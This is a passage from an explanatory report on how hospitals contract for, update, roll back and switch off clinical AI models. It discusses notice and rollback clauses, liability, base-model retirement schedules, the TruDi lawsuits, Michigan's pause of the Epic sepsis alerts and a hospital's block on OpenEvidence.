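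Under the model contract, the supplier must "coordinate all patching activities with the Customer prior to installation". If only the supplier can install a patch, it must do so within 30 days of release. It must also disclose whether and how a security fix affects the product's safety, functionality, reliability or performance, and warn the customer if a patch may change the customer's own settings. A hospital could argue that this last requirement protects an alert threshold it has chosen.

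The text deals with cybersecurity, and none of its 48 clauses covers retraining, rolling back to an earlier version or the right to refuse an update. Coordination gives the hospital some say over the date, but the 30-day limit restricts how long it can wait. That limit is sensible for a security patch but often too short for testing a retrained model.

In England, the NHS's *Can you manage and maintain this product after you adopt it*, part of a buyer's guide last edited in June 2025, lists questions to ask before purchase. They cover the vendor's approach to product and data updates, and its plans for product failure and for performance drift "outside of a margin that is acceptable to you". The guide doesn't suggest a margin, notice period or right of refusal. A vendor could answer every question honestly and still update whenever it liked, so the buyer has to turn the answers into contract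 terms.

### Notice and material change

The value of a notice clause depends mainly on which changes it covers. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a 2026 article on clinical AI governance, recommends notice of material changes that affect performance or authorised use. A vendor might not consider a new base model material if its own tests show no loss of quality, while the hospital may think it is the change that most needs testing.

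The contract can prevent this argument by listing the layers where any change counts: weights, base model, prompt, retrieved documents, default threshold and input requirements. For other changes, it can set a numerical cutoff, such as a rise or fall of more than 10% in alerts on an agreed set of cases.

*AI Procurement Clauses Lawyers Haven't Learned to Ask For* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, suggests that notices go to a named contact, through a defined channel, with a defined lead time. A blog is weak authority on contract law, but this would help with notices that reach only someone who has changed jobs.

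A month's notice is enough for a test on stored cases and a short silent run, but rarely enough to collect the new cases needed for a reliable comparison. Collecting those can take even a large health system months. Few vendors would wait that long, so the contract should require them to supply a test copy with the notice. It should also specify who checks the update. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* (2026) includes this among the questions common to all institutional contracts. If the contract doesn't specify this, the hospital and the vendor can each assume that the other has checked the update.

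### Delay, refusal and earlier versions

A right to delay an update lets the hospital keep its current version for a fixed time, and a right to refuse lets it keep that version until the contract ends. Neither right helps unless the vendor must also keep that version running. The pinning clause that tianpan.co describes therefore names the exact model and version and requires the vendor to keep it available for a set period.

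The clause should also cover the layers around the weights, because base-model suppliers often leave them out of their commitments. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined six suppliers, four of which offer pinned model names. Only Anthropic promises without restrictions that a pinned model will stay the same, but this promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. OpenAI states that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output.

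Hospitals need a separate promise that they can return to an earlier version, since they may discover a problem only after accepting an update. Mondaq's *Critical Considerations for AI Model Licensing Agreements in Healthcare* lists update approval and rollback among the obligations to negotiate. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends a right to return to a prior version "where feasible". Unless the contract states how long the vendor must keep that version ready, the vendor will usually decide what is feasible.

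### Suspension by the hospital or the vendor

A hospital can nearly always stop using a model, but it may have to keep paying for it. A clause allowing suspension without penalty would stop the fees while the hospital investigates a reasonable safety concern. Vendors may fear that customers will use such a clause to get out of a deal they regret. To address this, the contract could restart the fees, and charge for the missed period, if an agreed test shows that the model was performing as promised. From August 2028, EU hospitals will have a legal duty to suspend risky AI devices, and without such a clause they would have to keep paying for the devices while they are suspended.

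Vendors commonly reserve the right to suspend service, for instance over unpaid bills, security threats or misuse. For a clinical model, the hospital can ask for contract terms that require warning before a suspension over payment and allow immediate suspension only for safety or security.

Base-model suppliers keep broader powers. In every contract that *Auditing a Moving Target* examined, the supplier reserved the right to change or discontinue the service. Customers could leave, but that would do little to help a ward on the day the service stopped. Suppliers sometimes cut customers off. Abraham and Bucknall recount that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its Claude models in July 2025 under a clause on competing products. A clinical vendor is unlikely to count as a competitor, but it could still lose access in a dispute over terms, and its hospitals would then lose the product too.

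### Terms passed down from the base-model supplier

A vendor may promise its hospitals longer notice than its own supplier has promised it. Under the Health Sector Coordinating Council's model contract, a vendor gives 24 months' notice of a product's end of life and 36 months' notice of the end of support. Anthropic gives 60 days' notice before it deprecates a model. According to *Auditing a Moving Target*, that commitment is in Anthropic's documentation, not its commercial terms, so the company can change it at any time. A vendor whose product is built on Claude could keep its promise to hospitals only by moving the product to a newer model, perhaps more than once, and each move would be a behavioural update.

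The law firm Loeb, reporting on a roundtable it held in February 2026, warns that lawyers cannot draft adequate terms without knowing all the components of an AI product and their contract terms. The hospital should therefore ask for the base-model supplier's terms before it signs. It can also adopt the model contract's rule that the vendor is responsible for its subcontractors' compliance. The vendor would then be responsible if the base-model supplier failed to comply.

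Some inherited terms could defeat the purpose of buying the product. Official guidance in Ontario, analysed in *Regulating the drafting fiction* (2026), urges caution when an AI scribe vendor disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", because health care is usually high risk. Abraham and Bucknall note that the terms of Cohere, another base-model supplier, restrict benchmarking. If a vendor passed on such a restriction, a hospital could breach its contract by running an acceptance test. Hospitals should get written permission to test every version and share the results.

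### Which clauses are common

The public evidence suggests that clauses protecting the supplier are much more common than clauses giving the hospital control over updates.

| Clause | Status |
|---|---|
| Supplier may change or discontinue the service | Common: in all the base-model contracts that *Auditing a Moving Target* examined |
| Notice of security patches, with deadlines | Commonly negotiated for medical devices, and in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's model contract |
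| Notice of changes to the model | Recommended; in none of the base-model contracts |
| Pinned version | Offered in some suppliers' documentation; no base-model contract guarantees a stable model |
| Hospital approval of updates | Recommended by Mondaq |
| Return to an earlier version | Recommended, where feasible |
| Hospital's right to pause or disable | Recommended by *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* |

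The entry on security patches is based on Foley & Lardner's 2022 article *What Are You Doing to Protect Your Medical Devices from Cyberattacks*, so hospitals were negotiating patches well before most of them bought language models. Some large health systems may have obtained the recommended clauses in private negotiations.

### The dispute over a veto

Vendors have good reasons to oppose giving hospitals an unlimited right to refuse updates. If 200 hospitals could each stay on any version, the vendor might have to support a dozen, and repair and test each one whenever it found a fault in their shared code. A hospital that refused a safety fix would leave its patients exposed to a known danger, as some NHS hospitals did before WannaCry. Manufacturers also have a legal duty to correct unsafe devices, and a customer's refusal does not release them from it.

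A clinical vendor could also dislike a veto out of self-interest. Abraham and Bucknall expect base-model suppliers to resist rules on disclosing updates because these would raise costs, expose them to audits and reduce their flexibility. A veto could affect a clinical vendor in the same ways.

Hospitals can reply that they mostly need time. Many of Epic's customers stayed on version 1 of its sepsis model long after version 2 came out, so a large vendor can evidently keep two versions in use. CrowdStrike now lets customers delay even most of its security content. The argument about safety fixes applies only to the fixes themselves, so if a vendor combines an urgent repair with a retrained model and a new screen, the hospital can reasonably ask for the repair separately.

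A limited right to delay updates would address most of both sides' concerns. The hospital could, for example, postpone an ordinary update for 90 days, and the vendor would support the current version and the one before it. The hospital could not postpone a fix for a fault that endangers patients, but it could disable the model without penalty if it distrusted the fix. This would work less well for a product built on a base model whose supplier gives only 60 days' notice before withdrawing it, unless the vendor prepares replacements early.

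Small hospitals may lack the bargaining power to win even this. They could negotiate through a purchasing group such as Premier. A Premier staff member co-chaired the work on the council's model contract. The law firm Buchalter (2026) advises providers to list their existing technology contracts and raise AI terms when renewal approaches.

### Who pays when an update harms a patient

An injured patient can sue the hospital, the vendor or both, and is not bound by the contract between them. The contract does influence which of them finally pays, mainly through an *indemnity*, a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain claims. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Health Care AI Vendor Agreements Checklist*, most AI vendors explicitly disclaim any warranty that outputs are accurate. They may also resist broad indemnities, according to ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in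 Health Care*. If a customer cannot get a broad indemnity, Minnesota Lawyer's *AI vendor contracts shift risk to businesses, lawyers warn* (2025) suggests asking the vendor for proof of insurance or to accept liability up to a fixed amount.

The size of the vendor's liability cap affects how much of a loss the hospital bears. Suppose the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees of $200,000, and a patient wins $3 million from the hospital over a faulty update. The hospital and its insurer would bear $2.8 million, even if the vendor caused the fault.

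Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) called the legal answer unclear. Courts have since decided few cases that bear on updates, so hospitals have to reason from general rules on negligence and defective products.

**Installing a bad update.** A hospital is negligent if it takes less care than a reasonable hospital would and a patient is harmed as a result. If the vendor gave 60 days' notice and a test copy, and the hospital never ran the test, the notice and testing rights it had negotiated would be evidence against it. If the vendor changed its cloud model overnight without notice, the hospital would have had little chance to prevent the harm, and the patient's stronger claim would be against the vendor.

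*Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* (2026) proposes writing the division of responsibility into contracts. Clinicians would be responsible day to day, the vendor would take over once someone demonstrates a defect in the design or an update, and a no-fault fund would cover the remaining cases. A defect in an update would be difficult to demonstrate because someone would have to run both versions on the patient's data, which is impossible if the vendor has deleted the old one.

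The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make some of these claims easier. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by an update under its control, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

A hospital that refuses a good update can be liable even if other hospitals usually do the same. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios that could have warned of a storm, although most tugs did not carry them. Similarly, a patient whose sepsis went undetected could argue that the hospital should have moved to a better version years earlier. The patient would still have to show that the new version would have raised an alert in time and that earlier treatment would have helped. A hospital that had tested the new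 version and found it worse on its own patients would have a good defence. The EU directive's recitals say that a manufacturer should not be liable where the owner fails to install a safety update the manufacturer supplied, so a hospital with a right to refuse updates also takes on some of the risk.

A hospital's liability for failing to notice a change to a model depends on what it should have known. Even if the vendor updated the model without notice, the hospital might be negligent if it ignored an obvious sign, such as a sudden doubling of alerts. Its position is worse if it left a notice unread, because the vendor can prove that it sent the warning. A hospital that never monitors its models could also struggle to recover money from the vendor, since it would not know when the problem began.

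### The TruDi lawsuits

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added AI to the system. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026), the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one patient injury during the system's first three years or so on the market, before AI was added, and of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events afterward. These later reports say that at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, most of them when the system allegedly misinformed surgeons about the position of their instruments.

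Erin Ralph had a stroke after an operation in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough had one after an operation by the same surgeon in May 2023. Both sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One suit claims that the product was "arguably safer before integrating changes in the software to incorporate artificial intelligence". Fernihough's suit also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations.

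Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it distributed the TruDi system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI caused any alleged injury. In its view, the FDA reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong.

The reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, but this does not establish that AI was the cause. The figures do not include how many operations used the system in each period, and wider use would produce more reports even if the risk stayed the same. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, sometimes describe the same incident more than once, and cannot be used alone to assign blame. The increase justifies an investigation, which would need the number of operations and the software version used in each.

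The version matters because an update to TruDi introduced a fault. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) records that software version 2.3.1 could display the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place, and lists the cause as "Software Design Change". Acclarent told customers to stop using the affected curettes with the system until they had version 2.3.2. The record does not mention AI, and the two lawsuits concern balloon procedures, so the recall does not support the claim that AI caused the strokes. But it shows that comparing the number of reports before and after 2021 can mix the effects of AI with those of other software changes.

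The plaintiffs have had to go to court for the evidence that could distinguish between these causes. *Mandamus Relief Granted for Presuit Deposition and Production Order* (eDiscovery Today, 2024) reports that in June 2024 a Texas appeals court spared Acclarent from giving testimony and documents before Ralph had sued. In January 2025, her lawyers sought evidence from the surgeon, who was not a party to her case, according to court records cited by the AI Incident Database. On September 21, 2026, another Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition over redacted parts of documents in a lawsuit, according to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. In that ruling, the court made no finding about what caused the injuries.

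## Going back to an earlier version

A contract can entitle a hospital to an earlier version of a model, but the hospital can use that version only if someone can still run it. That requires the old weights and code, the old threshold, the old prompt if the model writes text, and input data in the format the old version uses. The hospital also needs a machine to run the model on and a person with the authority to order the change.

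### What has to be kept together

In *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare*, Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026) reviewed research on models that hospitals train jointly without pooling patient records. They propose recording the software container (a package with the program and everything it needs to run), training settings, each hospital's test results and approval status with every version of the weights. Because each hospital converts its own records into the model's inputs, they would also give that conversion a version number. If a new version fails, they would return to the last approved version, which may be older than the last one in use.

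A vendor can lose a language model's prompt or settings while the model is still available. OpenAI let customers store prompts on its servers but scheduled that service to end on November 30, 2026. A vendor that kept no copy would lose its prompt. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of the company's programming interface rejects the temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary. A vendor that relied on a low temperature for more consistent summaries would have to go back to the older interface version as well as the older model.

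For a cloud model, the hospital needs a contractual right to a rollback and a contact at the vendor who can carry one out at night. FDA permission is seldom an obstacle, because a manufacturer can return a device to the specifications the agency last cleared without a new submission. If the FDA has cleared the newer version separately, the manufacturer has to work out whether it may still supply the older one.

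### From detection to a confirmed return

Suppose an emergency department uses a model to warn of sepsis. Three weeks after an update, nurses report that it gives no alert for patients who are clearly ill. The technology owner finds the update in the log, and the business owner turns off the alerts while staff screen patients by hand.

Before anyone restores the old version, analysts run it on the cases the nurses reported. If it misses them too, the fault is probably elsewhere, perhaps in the data feed, and a rollback would lose the update's benefits without fixing the problem. If it catches them, the technology owner restores all its parts and runs the restored version on stored cases that still have their old scores. A sepsis model with fixed weights should give the same scores again, so a different score means that some part was not restored.

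This check is weaker for language models because their answers vary between runs. Abraham and Bucknall found that customers also cannot verify the version name returned with each answer. The hospital can still test whether the restored version meets its written requirements, such as including every allergy in a summary.

The hospital then has to find the patients whose care the newer version influenced. That version scored 4,200 visits in three weeks. Analysts run the old version on the same inputs and might find that the two versions disagree on whether to raise an alert in 5% of visits, or 210. If the old version alone would have raised an alert in 150 of those visits, clinicians review those patients first, starting with any still in hospital. In the other 60 visits, only the newer version raised an alert, and some of those patients may have received antibiotics they did not need. The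 review is possible only if the hospital stored the inputs or can rebuild them as they were at the time.

Restoring an earlier version can mislead staff. If the newer version flagged a patient at ten o'clock and the restored version shows no alert at eleven, a nurse may think the patient has improved. Existing alerts should therefore stay open until a clinician has seen the patient. Summaries drafted by the newer version also remain in the chart, where the restored model may use them as input, so someone has to correct or mark the faulty ones.

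### Documented rollbacks

Detailed public accounts of a hospital returning a clinical AI model to an earlier version are hard to find. Gorkhali and Shrestha recommend rollback but describe no hospital that has done it. The nearest medical example is the group of pacemakers that reverted to their previous firmware after an incomplete update, but those pacemakers did not run AI models. Outside medicine, ChatGPT users could ask for GPT-4o back after it was withdrawn, but only OpenAI could restore it. OpenAI (2026) says it did so after some paying users asked for more time, and then set February 13, 2026 as the model's final retirement date in ChatGPT.

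Clinical rollbacks may well be more common than the public record suggests, because a cloud vendor can restore an earlier version overnight and its customers may never notice. Without published cases, nobody can say how long a rollback usually takes, how often it fails, or whether hospitals find the affected patients in time to help them. The steps above come from general software practice and experience with other devices, so a hospital should rehearse them before relying on them.

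### What can block the return

A change in the record system's data format can make an intact old version of the model unusable. For example, a laboratory might switch its results for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, and the vendor might adapt the model to the new units in its next update. A normal result of 1.0 would then arrive as 88. The old version would read this as 88 milligrams per decilitre, an impossibly high level, and treat a healthy patient as having severe kidney failure. Before going back to the old version, the hospital would need a small program to convert the results to the old units, and it would have to test that program with the old version.

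An update that closes a security hole is harder to undo, because restoring the whole earlier release reopens the hole. The pacemakers that went back to their old firmware worked, but attackers could still exploit the fault. For an AI model, the best solution is usually to run the old weights under the repaired code. Microsoft, for example, patches the software that runs its generally available models while keeping their weights fixed. If the vendor cannot separate the weights from the code, the hospital could run the old release on an isolated part of its network, as long as the model needs no outside connection.

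Sometimes the previous version is under recall. For example, a hospital that disliked version 2.3.2 of the TruDi surgical navigation system could not safely use the affected curettes after going back to the recalled version 2.3.1. It would have to use an even older release that the manufacturer had confirmed was free of the fault, or operate without that function.

Staff may also depend on something the old version cannot do. Suppose an update extends a deterioration model to children, and the children's ward stops calculating its paper warning score. Returning to the adults-only version would leave the ward with neither the model nor the score. The ward has to resume using the paper score before the rollback takes effect, and nurses who joined after the update may need training in it.

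### Retired base models

The clearest obstacle to going back is that the supplier no longer runs the base model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google serve their own models, while Microsoft's Azure and Amazon's Bedrock host models from several companies. The table gives the policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon as of late 2026, and those of Google and Microsoft as of May. Amazon's entry follows AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026.

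| Company | Notice before retirement | A product that still calls the old version | Recovery afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; possibly 2 weeks for previews | Stops working | Dedicated capacity in some cases |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Stops working | None at present; Anthropic keeps the weights |
| Google | No fixed period; date announced after the next stable version is out | Stops working; an auto-updated alias moves to the newest version | None |
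| Microsoft | 60 days, with the date set 18 months ahead at launch | Moves to the replacement, or stops if the customer has turned upgrades off or reserved its own capacity | None |
| AWS | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Stops working | Private arrangement with the model's provider |

OpenAI can retire a model faster for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft can order an emergency retirement. Notice can also be shorter than the general rule. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Three months is half the minimum notice for generally available models, and OpenAI does not explain which exception applies. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least six months' notice for older models on Bedrock but lists Claude 3 Haiku with only 34 days in some Asian regions.

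The policies can also change. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* still listed at least six months' notice. That figure had a footnote, so it may not have covered every model. The same month, Anthropic gave 76 days' notice for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Microsoft's automatic upgrades keep a product working but can replace its model without the hospital's knowledge. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved customers with standard regional deployments in eight regions from two GPT-4o versions to GPT-5.1. In its separate cloud for US government customers, it moved one of those versions to GPT-4.1. Two hospitals with the same product could therefore have ended up with different models. A vendor can turn off automatic upgrades, but the product then stops working on the model's retirement date. Turning them off is often better for clinical use, because staff will notice a missing summary sooner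 than a slightly worse one.

Moving to another host can lengthen or shorten the time a vendor can keep using a model. In June 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 for retirement on October 14, three months before OpenAI's own date. But a vendor that has trained its own variant of GPT-4o can keep it on Microsoft's Azure until October 2027, while such a variant on OpenAI's service will be retired with GPT-4o in January 2027.

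Google's published dates are less useful for planning. *Gemini deprecations* gives only the earliest possible shutdown dates, and in June 2026 it listed a preview as the recommended replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stable model. An earlier preview in the same line had lasted 111 days. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a post on Google's developer forum, a customer reports finding a retirement date of October 20, 2026 for the model on one Google page and no announced date on another.

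### The time needed to validate a replacement

Anthropic announced on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. Suppose a vendor's discharge-summary tool used that model, and the vendor began work on the replacement the day of the announcement. The durations below are assumptions for a hospital with analysts available and a committee that answers quickly.

| Step | Days | Ends |
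|---|---|---|
| Vendor adjusts its prompt and tests the new model | 28 | October 28 |
| Hospital triages the update and tests it on stored charts | 21 | November 18 |
| Silent run | 28 | December 16 |
| Limited release | 28 | January 13, 2027 |
| Old version stays available after full release | 60 | March 14, 2027 |

The whole schedule takes 165 days, and Anthropic's service withdraws the old model on day 61, twelve days into the silent run. The hospital then has to use a version it has not finished testing or have staff write the summaries. With 45 days' notice, the old model would become unavailable during the test on stored charts. With three months, it would become unavailable during the limited release, so a hospital that found a problem on the first wards could not go back to it. Only the six-month period covers every step, with about 18 days to spare.

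Microsoft announces a model's retirement date well in advance but names its official replacement only 90 to 120 days before that date. Even with 120 days' notice, full release of the replacement would come on day 105, leaving only 15 days to find a fault and go back to the old model.

A vendor that already used Sonnet 4.5 on Bedrock would be better off, because AWS keeps it there until April 8, 2027. But customers may lose access to a retiring model after 15 days without using it, which could easily happen once every hospital has moved to the replacement. The vendor should therefore send the old version a few test cases every week, which would also show that it can still roll back. A vendor not using the model on Bedrock by October 8, 2026 could not start afterwards.

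Starting before the retirement notice arrives helps most. Anthropic, for instance, lists February 5, 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Opus 4.6. A vendor that allowed 165 days before that date would have begun on August 24, 2026, while one that waited for the minimum notice might begin on December 7.

### Three ways to keep the old version

A hospital can run the old version silently alongside the new one, as the health systems in the Epic study did after switching their alerts. It can then switch back quickly, knows from daily use that the old version still works, and already has both scores for every patient it may need to review. The hospital must pay for a second set of computing and someone to maintain it, but the computing need not be expensive. Take a tool that writes 10,000 summaries a month, each from 20,000 tokens (pieces of words) of chart and with 500 tokens of output.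 Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a personal blog, gives Bedrock's price for the ageing Claude 3.5 Sonnet as $6 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, which would come to $1,350 a month. However, the silent copy stops working when its supplier retires it, and a change to the shared data feed can break both versions at once.

A hospital that holds a model's weights can keep using that version after a supplier retires it. AWS plans to withdraw several models with public weights, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, from Bedrock on March 30, 2027, but anyone with a copy can go on running them elsewhere. Storing the weights is cheap. The Brussels hospital's model has 235 billion of them, which take up about 470 gigabytes at two bytes each. Running a model is more expensive. That hospital's server cost $400,000, and a server without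 room for two versions has to unload one before it can start the other. The hospital also has to maintain and secure software that its supplier may have stopped repairing. Hospitals cannot hold the weights of closed models such as Claude, and a clinical vendor may refuse to hand over weights that represent most of its product's value.

The vendor could instead place a copy with an *escrow agent*, a company that stores it and releases it under agreed conditions, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. This protects the vendor's secrets better than giving every hospital the weights, and hospitals could share the agent's fee. But a release may take days or weeks, which is too slow for a fault that needs fixing the same day, and the hospital would still need hardware and staff to run the model. The vendor also cannot deposit a base model it does not own. None of the suppliers' retirement policies above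 includes such a deposit.

A hosting company can hold a copy that is ready to run. Abraham and Bucknall note that Replicate, which identifies each version by a hash, keeps old versions available to its customers. The vendor would need the right to upload the weights, and the hospital would have to approve the host for patient data. With either kind of third party, the contract should require a full test restoration at least once a year, because a deposit may lack a password, a settings file or the program that prepares the inputs.

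## Switching a clinical model off

A hospital that cannot roll back a model, or does not know which version to trust, can still stop using it. Clinicians, vendors and base-model suppliers can also stop a model, with effects ranging from one patient to every customer.

### Five levels of shutdown

The table orders the stops by reach. The speeds are rough estimates, based on where each control sits.

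| Stop | Who can do it | How fast | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clinician ignores an output | Anyone who sees the output | Seconds | Usually nobody else |
| A unit silences its alerts | The unit's manager, often with an analyst | Minutes to days | Staff on that unit |
| A hospital turns the tool off | Hospital IT, once the person in charge decides | Minutes after the decision | Hospital staff, if someone tells them |
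| A vendor suspends the product for all customers | The vendor | Minutes for a cloud service, longer for software on hospitals' own servers | Hospitals, from a notice or from missing outputs |
| A base-model supplier withdraws the model | The supplier or the cloud host | Immediately, or on an announced date | The vendor first and clinicians last |

Ignoring an output protects only the patient in front of the clinician. AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* describes an error at Intermountain Health, a health system based in Salt Lake City. A nurse had written that housekeeping had turned over a room, and a summarisation tool reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A doctor who notices the error can ignore it, but the tool may make a similar mistake in the next chart, and whoever maintains it will not know. Joyce and colleagues suggest putting thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside the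 output, so that people who can act on the tool itself also learn of the problem.

When a unit or hospital silences an alert, staff may not notice. A missing discharge summary is obvious, but an empty list of sepsis alerts looks the same whether the alerts are off or no patient has sepsis. A nurse who normally works elsewhere could wrongly assume that no patient has it. The screen should therefore show that the tool is off, and the nurse in charge should mention it at each change of shift.

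A vendor can protect patients by switching off a faulty model at hospitals that have not noticed the fault. A regulator that orders a stop usually relies on the vendor to carry it out. But the vendor does not know whether each ward has enough staff at the time to work without the model.

### The University of Michigan's pause

The Epic Sepsis Model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours. The University of Michigan's hospital raised an alert for inpatients at a score of 6. These alerts were often wrong even before the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a study of nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. The model flagged almost one patient in five, but only 12% of them had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged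 patients to find one with sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

In the spring of 2020, nurses reported a sharp rise in alerts. Karandeep Singh, who headed the hospital's committee on clinical AI, recalls in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that alerts reached "levels that felt untenable". The committee stopped them in April, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

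Singh and others explained the decision in a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021). They attributed the problem to *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. Before the pandemic, a fever in a hospital patient was a useful sign of bacterial sepsis. Once many patients had fevers from a virus, fever became a less reliable sign of sepsis, and the model produced alerts that the letter's writers described as spurious.

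The letter also says the committee decided to "decommission" the model, while a later study calls the stop a pause. "Pause" fits better, because Michigan was one of the four health systems that later moved their alerts to the model's second version. No account from 2021 gives the date alerts resumed or describes how nurses watched for sepsis in the meantime.

### Alert volume in 24 hospitals

The later study, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), examined whether the nurses' reports matched the number of alerts. The team collected scores from hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan, and aligned them by the week of each system's first COVID-19 case. For every hospital, it used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The counts are therefore comparable between hospitals, but they may differ from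 what nurses saw at a hospital with other settings.

| Time from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

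The increase in alerts that nurses at Michigan had noticed was real. Between three weeks before the first case and three weeks after it, alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert generally rose at larger hospitals and varied more at smaller ones.

The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations, so many of their healthier patients were no longer there. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would ever have triggered an alert, the original 953 alerts a day would have come to 14% of the remaining patients, not 21%. The drop in patient numbers also cannot explain the additional 410 alerts a day.

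The model may have flagged more people because the new patients were sicker. More than a quarter of patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, so a good model should have flagged more people. Alternatively, the model may have become less accurate and was raising false alarms about viral fevers.

The study cannot distinguish between these two causes because it counted alerts without checking which patients had sepsis. If 12% of alerts were correct throughout, as in Michigan's earlier figures, correct alerts would have risen from about 114 to 164 a day, and the model would have been as accurate as before. If all 410 additional alerts were false, the correct share would have fallen to about 8%. The letter's explanation is plausible, but these figures do not establish it, and Singh later gave both causes as possible.

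The committee could justify a pause without knowing the answer, because nurses could not respond to that many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues also point out that hospitals had built their responses around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong steps for a COVID-19 patient.

Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with an alert had risen from 9% to 15% by the second week. A hospital that checked this figure daily might have started its review a week or more before Michigan's pause, without waiting for nurses to complain.

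### Shutdown plans made before launch

Some American health systems now prepare for a shutdown before they start using a tool. Bruce (2026) reports this in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, citing Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health and other health technology leaders.

Joyce and colleagues recommend that the team proposing a tool set safety limits in advance and plan how to pause or disable the tool if it crosses one. The plan should include a substitute workflow so that care continues. It should also name the people who review the monitoring results and the person who makes the final decision on safety. Staff also need a set process for escalating serious events to the AI committee and senior leaders.

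For a sepsis model, such a plan might allow the nursing supervisor on duty to order the alerts stopped at any hour. An analyst on call would then switch them off, and nurses would measure temperature, pulse and breathing every four hours for patients at risk. The plan should also state what must happen before the alerts are switched back on, because otherwise a pause can last indefinitely without anyone deciding to extend it.

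A plan with numerical limits works only for faults that someone measures. Jeff Gautney, chief information officer of Rush, a Chicago health system, expects staff who use a tool to notice when it starts to go wrong, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI investment strategy for health systems*. That worked at Michigan because excessive alerts are obvious to staff. Staff are much less likely to notice missing alerts, so a hospital that relies on their impressions will tend to stop models that alert too often sooner than models that miss patients.

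Hospitals can also be slow to remove tools. In the same article, Sudipto Srivastava of Montefiore Health System in New York describes hospitals as "really good at addition" and bad at subtraction. CommonSpirit Health, with 150 hospitals, is a partial exception. Its 25-member committee has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI, AHA reports, and it dropped an AI scribe vendor that could not meet its patient data requirements, though this happened while the two were renegotiating their contract. CommonSpirit has 260 AI tools in use, and each needs someone who can stop it outside working hours without waiting for the committee.

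These accounts come mostly from executives describing their own organisations and from experts giving advice. They show that hospitals are thinking about shutdown earlier, but they are weak evidence that the controls work. A hospital could test its controls by turning a tool off for one planned shift and checking whether staff followed the substitute workflow.

### Monument Health's block on OpenEvidence

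A hospital may also block a tool even if nobody has found fault with its answers. Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence, a service that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. It did so after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (November 2026). The article, which cites the news site STAT, adds that Monument's chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, faced objections after restricting access.

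The objections are understandable because clinicians use the service widely. Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 US clinicians submitted 271 million queries, according to a study in *JAMA*. Clinicians can start using such a tool on their own, so a hospital that decides to block it may have no contract with the vendor, no named owner and no substitute ready. The hospital can block the service on its own network and computers, but a physician could still reach it on a personal phone. Blocking the service also does not retrieve information the physician has already entered.

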